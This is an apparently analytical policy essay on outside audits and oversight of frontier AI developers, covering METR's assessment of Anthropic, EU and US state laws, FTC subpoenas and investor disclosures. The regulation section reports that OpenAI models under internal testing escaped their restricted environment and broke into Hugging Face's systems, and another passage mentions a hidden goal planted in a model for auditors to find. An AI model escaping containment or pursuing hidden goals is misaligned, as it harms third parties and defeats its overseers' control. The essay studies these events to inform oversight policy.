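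Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those are good reasons to hide a training method, and the second is also a safety reason. But Anthropic alone decided which details qualified. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

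Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A less drastic remedy would be for a second evaluator, with no stake in METR's reputation, to read the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Redactions could also expire, since a training method is no longer secret once rivals have worked it out.

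### Permanent access or graded audits

Amodei's September proposal would make embedded assessment routine. Each leading developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of employees. The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Assessing training could be especially valuable because a problem there may not show up in the finished model's test results. METR has published its own plan, which includes examining a company's internal incidents and asking whether its training might hide signs of worse problems.

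Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses.

Anthropic's conduct during METR's assessment gives some reason for caution about that last measure. METR had planned to check how the company split its computing between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a practical reason, and the embedded team may yet do the work. But an evaluator who can look only at what the company continues to allow is in a much weaker position than an employee-like pass suggests. METR at least disclosed that the check had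 been dropped, which the silent exit in the spring pilot would not have guaranteed.

Brundage and colleagues had proposed a more formal system in January, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outsiders would use secure access to private information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against agreed standards. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors would examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level to become a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level to be a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

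The levels would fix a weakness in current practice. "METR agreed with Anthropic" can refer to a light reading of one section or to eleven weeks with internal data, and a newspaper reader would struggle to tell which. METR's November assessment was thorough by the standards of the field, but it would fall well short of the highest level because Anthropic supplied nearly all the data and could turn down requests. However, a level describes only how thoroughly the auditors investigated, and the public could easily mistake a high level for a good result.

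The two designs can work together. An embedded team could do an audit and state its level, which would tell readers how much the team could check. Neither design solves the problem of secret evidence, because an auditor at the highest level would see more than METR did but might be able to publish just as little. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

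### Working beside the people you assess

An outside assessor who spends months in a company's offices may come to share its view of what is normal. After hearing the staff explain their shortcuts, the assessor may stop noticing things that would have alarmed them in the first week, even without meaning to favour the company.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would bar many people with such ties from auditing their friends. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

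Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This seems right, and it is the biggest difference between the two. Bank supervisors may also grow too fond of the bank, but they answer to a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it disliked their last report.

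Outside assessors can also be tempted by the prospect of a job at the company they are assessing. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a role, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The review could catch errors in the work, but it would be less likely to reveal questions the person had chosen not to ask.

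*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence does not cover such cases well. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also cannot prevent a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. METR acknowledged this risk in its own case in November, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its access to companies.

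Better rules, such as a ban on discussing jobs with a company during an assessment, could reduce some of these problems. Anthropic's plan to use several organisations would help if they reached their conclusions separately. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and SecureBio, another of its evaluators, have different ties to the company from METR's, so agreement among all three would be stronger evidence than agreement among three groups with similar personal ties. The most useful protection might be to have an embedded team collect the evidence and colleagues who never work at the company decide what it shows. Those colleagues would also need to see the unredacted material.

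METR showed little sign in November of having become deferential to Anthropic. It told readers that most of the best evidence was missing, criticised the wording of the August report and disclosed the dropped check. But its main finding was close to what Anthropic's leaders already believed. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The two organisations may agree because they saw the same facts, or because their staff belong to the same circles and have worried about the same thing for years. Because an evaluator can adopt a company's fears as easily as its confidence, METR's independence will be better tested when it finds something that Anthropic's leaders do not already believe.

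Anthropic could respond to such a finding by ending the arrangement, but everyone who had read the October announcement would be able to see that it had. A company could have left the spring pilot without anyone knowing it had taken part.

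## Laws, investigations and filings that test safety claims

Unlike evaluators, customers or journalists, regulators can order AI developers to hand over evidence, set rules for who may review it and punish false statements. A company also cannot quietly withdraw from a legal investigation, as it could have from METR's spring pilot. By December 2026, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had both demanded information from AI developers, but two of the three American state laws on the most advanced models had not yet taken effect.

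### What the EU requires and can inspect

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models powerful enough to do harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, though the Act lets it do all of this testing itself. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model from theft.

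AI providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes outside evaluation. Meta declined to sign in 2025. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the signatories' promise to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers might use the second exception often because the field has so few evaluators.

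To qualify under the Code, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they see. These conditions cover competence and discretion, but not fees from the developer, shares in it or past jobs there. Only the word "independent" rules out conflicts of interest, and a developer and its critics could interpret that word very differently.

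The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through carelessness. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning, but had to correct this after looking further. Giving the Commission the same careless answer could have led to a fine.

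It is less clear how much of a model inspectors can examine. The Act allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the connection through which other software sends a model requests and receives its answers.) The clause does not mention a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft of the detailed rules covered model weights as well as APIs, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported these broad powers in its reply to the draft.

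Access to the weights lets inspectors train away a model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them, or study its internal workings. Only auditors with that kind of access found the hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. But a leak of the weights could not be undone, and anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's protections. A provider could also object that the Act mentions source code but not weights, and that detailed rules are only allowed to implement the Act.

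If inspectors examined the weights on the developer's own machines, the developer would not have to send out a copy. Inspectors would depend on the developer to load the right model, but could check by comparing its answers with the public version's. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An opening passage of the text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify the means, components and conditions of access. The argument over weights will probably return when the Commission first specifies something a developer does not want to hand over.

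So far the Commission has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described recent incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table relies mainly on a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and on the text of the California and Illinois laws.

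| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy |
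| False or misleading statements | Banned, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Banned | Banned, with California's exception |
| Whistleblowers the act protects | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents | Left to general labour law | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
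| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Law firms disagree about the maximum penalty for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while Latham & Watkins gives a higher figure. Either amount is small for these companies. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million for one proven breach of the EU's rules, and up to $1 million in California.

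The laws require developers to publish documents that most leading developers already produce, and a system card can count as the report on a new model. The laws also require developers to follow their safety frameworks once published. A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also write the framework loosely from the start. *Embedded Assessments* collects what three companies promise about outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will do so "when available and feasible". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken any of these promises.

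California's ban on false statements has more force because a company cannot rewrite it. The ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. New York's act also bans false statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

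Anthropic's statement in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard such a case could be. California's attorney general could argue that the sentence misled readers by leaving out the doubts in the private version of the report. Anthropic could answer that it wrote in good faith, but the exception also requires a statement to be reasonable. To judge that, an investigator would want to see the private version, which ordinary readers would not have known about. The attorney general could demand a copy.

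### Protections that lawmakers removed

California's legislature had considered a much stronger bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Assessments of models that developers use internally became confidential, with summaries going only to the state's emergency office. Lawmakers also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

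In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not apply to the break-in. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A regulator who learns only of disasters on that scale has little chance to compare a developer's safety claims with its near misses.

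Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility. The act now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. The contractors who worked with Anthropic's bioweapon filters turned off could have noticed a problem, but they would not have qualified for protection. Neither would an embedded evaluator, who is not an employee.

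Illinois protects the same narrow group of employees when they report to state or federal authorities or to managers who can act on the report. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. New York's general labour law covers contractors as well as employees, so a contractor there may have better protection even without a special AI rule.

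### How Illinois words its audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in early July 2026.

The act does not define "independent", but neither the developer nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party", and payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor must be competent, and the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, along with the auditor's procedures for managing them.

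The act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Shares owned by the audit firm presumably count, while an ordinary fee presumably doesn't, since the act allows developers to pay their auditors. It is less clear whether an auditor's employee may own shares, or whether a diversified fund like Epoch AI's would disqualify its holder. Accenture's business of installing Claude for clients depends on Anthropic's success, but a court might consider this an interest in Anthropic's products and not in Anthropic.

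The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, has a clearer rule. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares its yearly audits with the Illinois ones. Article 37 of that act sets out what independence means:

| Possible conflict | EU Code of Practice for AI | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |
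| Shares | Not mentioned | Probably banned for the firm, unclear for its staff | Covered by a general ban on conflicts of interest |
| Consulting for the same company | Not mentioned | Unclear | Banned on related matters for a year before and after the audit |
| A long relationship | Not mentioned | No limit | No more than ten years in a row |

Under the Digital Services Act's rule, a company in Accenture's position would probably have to choose between auditing and consulting on the same subject. Illinois could copy this rule rather than write a new one.

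The Illinois audit also checks compliance with only one section of the act, which contains the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on new models. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer whose framework required very little could pass the audit with a dangerous model. But the audited section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a conscientious auditor might ask what evidence supports a rating of "very low". That part of the audit would then test the safety claim itself. The act does not specify how deeply the auditor should investigate.

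Auditors are entitled to unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act, and to whatever else they reasonably need. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version, saying what kind of material it cut and why, for each cut, as far as it safely can. The state also receives a redacted version. This is strange, because the act already exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests. Officials who doubted a redaction would have to challenge it without first seeing what it covered.

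### The FTC and deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an AI developer's safety claims without a law specific to AI, because it can act against deceptive business practices of any kind. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices, and the agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer advertised that its filter blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests, it would already need tests that support that figure.

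*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent the companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises Curi's account. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to third-party AI organisations. These details came from one unnamed person, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also reported the subpoenas.

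Asking for both marketing and incident records lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew at the time. If the third parties include outside evaluators, the agency could also learn what they found and what the developers cut from their reports. A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation.

The FTC's usual remedies are weak for this purpose. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. It also keeps the documents from an investigation confidential, so if it closed this one without suing, the public might never learn whether the safety claims were true.

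Consumer law also fits some safety claims better than others. A customer who relied on a false promise about privacy is an obvious victim. But a claim that a model cannot help make a bioweapon mainly concerns people who may never use the model, and the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to the model's users. This may be possible with a company like Anthropic, which tries to attract customers by presenting itself as careful.

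### Telling investors about a threshold

Investors became another audience for Anthropic's safety claims when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the statement misstates a material fact, or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to question what the company says.

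Investors' claims can be far larger than a state fine. If a company sold $10 billion in shares and their price fell by 20 per cent when a misstatement was revealed, buyers could claim up to $2 billion. The company could reduce that amount by showing that something else had caused part of the fall.

Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers expected as well as observed progress. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

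A forecast in a prospectus carries some risk for the company. American law gives established public companies some protection when their predictions turn out wrong, as long as they warned investors properly. That protection does not cover a company's first public offering, although courts still consider clear warnings. Anthropic therefore had good reason to state exactly what it based its judgement on.

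Opinions can create liability too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that told investors it believed a risk was "very low" without having run the obvious tests could mislead them in the same way. The court added that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. If Anthropic had used its August wording about the "factor of 2" in a prospectus, investors and the company could both have cited the ruling in their favor.

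These rules make a prospectus more believable than a press release, but lawyers also tend to add warnings because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out and will seldom sue over one that it exaggerated. Anthropic's admission served partly to protect it from lawsuits, so it deserves less extra weight than an admission that could only hurt the company. It is still a useful check, since Anthropic cannot easily tell investors that it has crossed a threshold and tell everyone else that it hasn't.

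Investor lawsuits protect people who lose money on shares, so they would not help the victims of an accident that did not lower the share price. They also usually begin only after the harm has occurred.

### Promises without a penalty

Governments have also obtained voluntary promises about outside testing. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the security testing of their models before release. The companies did not agree on a standard for independence or a penalty for breaking the promise. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

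Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

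A specific public promise can later become legally enforceable. If a company advertised that outsiders inspected its systems and then stopped the inspections without telling anyone, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. If the promise was in the company's safety framework, California could penalise the company for breaking it. The Paris Call is worded too loosely to be enforced this way, because each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate. A promise also gives the public no right to see the evidence, and a company can openly withdraw its promise without breaking any law.

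### Who would do the checking

Regulators' staffing and expertise are more limited than their legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. In California and Illinois, developers send their reports to emergency management agencies, which are used to dealing with wildfires and floods. Officials there can notice a late report or a missing document, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a test had drawn out a model's full abilities.

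The EU can appoint outside experts, but it has very few to choose from. METR already advises the European AI Office under contract, while METR staff also work inside Anthropic. METR may do both jobs well, but the AI Office would not get a second opinion by asking it about Anthropic. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois too. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires. The firm suggests that developers consider companies that audit computer security, which could learn what else they need before 2028.

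The shortage has already limited urgent work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments* notes that they could not question the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Yearly audits would demand far more. If eight developers each needed six specialists for half a year, the audits would require 24 full-time specialists with no financial interest in any developer they checked.

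People also move between the bodies that write the rules, enforce them and have to follow them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment on how California should carry out SB 53, discloses where its contributors went afterwards. One joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports. Another went to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and two to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. A regulator that recruits from such a small group will often be judging former colleagues, though the state needs people who understand the subject and nothing suggests that these moves affected the report.

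### Should the law require audits?

If the law required every large developer to publish an audit each year, none could skip one unnoticed. A missing audit would be a violation, and readers would no longer have to guess whether an unfavourable review existed. An auditor would also have a legal right to see what it needed, which METR lacked when Anthropic dropped part of its assessment. Cooley argues that audits can reveal weaknesses before they cause serious trouble, and can give regulators, customers and the public more confidence in a model. That confidence could be misplaced if the audit was poor.

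Cooley also warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and its findings could be used in lawsuits. It recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers secret. This is ordinary advice from a firm that represents companies, but it shows a drawback of audits. Employees may write less down and speak less freely to the auditor if the report can be used against them. METR learned a lot from voluntary conversations that a cautious lawyer might have stopped.

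Another argument against audits is that they may lock in the wrong standard too early. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Auditors who had to apply an outdated checklist might miss new dangers, and small audit teams could spend their time confirming that a company had published its documents on schedule. *Trust but Verify* also treats transparency as a first step, because it gives lawmakers evidence for later rules, but says California will need to strengthen its system of outside assessment.

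The evidence from Gujarat supports compulsory audits only if someone other than the audited company controls them. Illinois has adopted a requirement for yearly audits, but not the assigned auditors, central payment or repeat checks that made audit reports in Gujarat more reliable. The state will collect fees from large developers to run the act, so it could also collect the auditors' pay from them and choose the auditors itself. It could do this, and require an unredacted copy of each report, even with only two or three qualified firms to choose from.

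California may revisit the question before Illinois holds its first audit. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined two of the bills California lawmakers introduced on 7 December and strongly endorsed one, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

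Congress could overrule the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft bill that would set federal rules and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027 as written, Illinois might have to wait until 2030 for its first audit.
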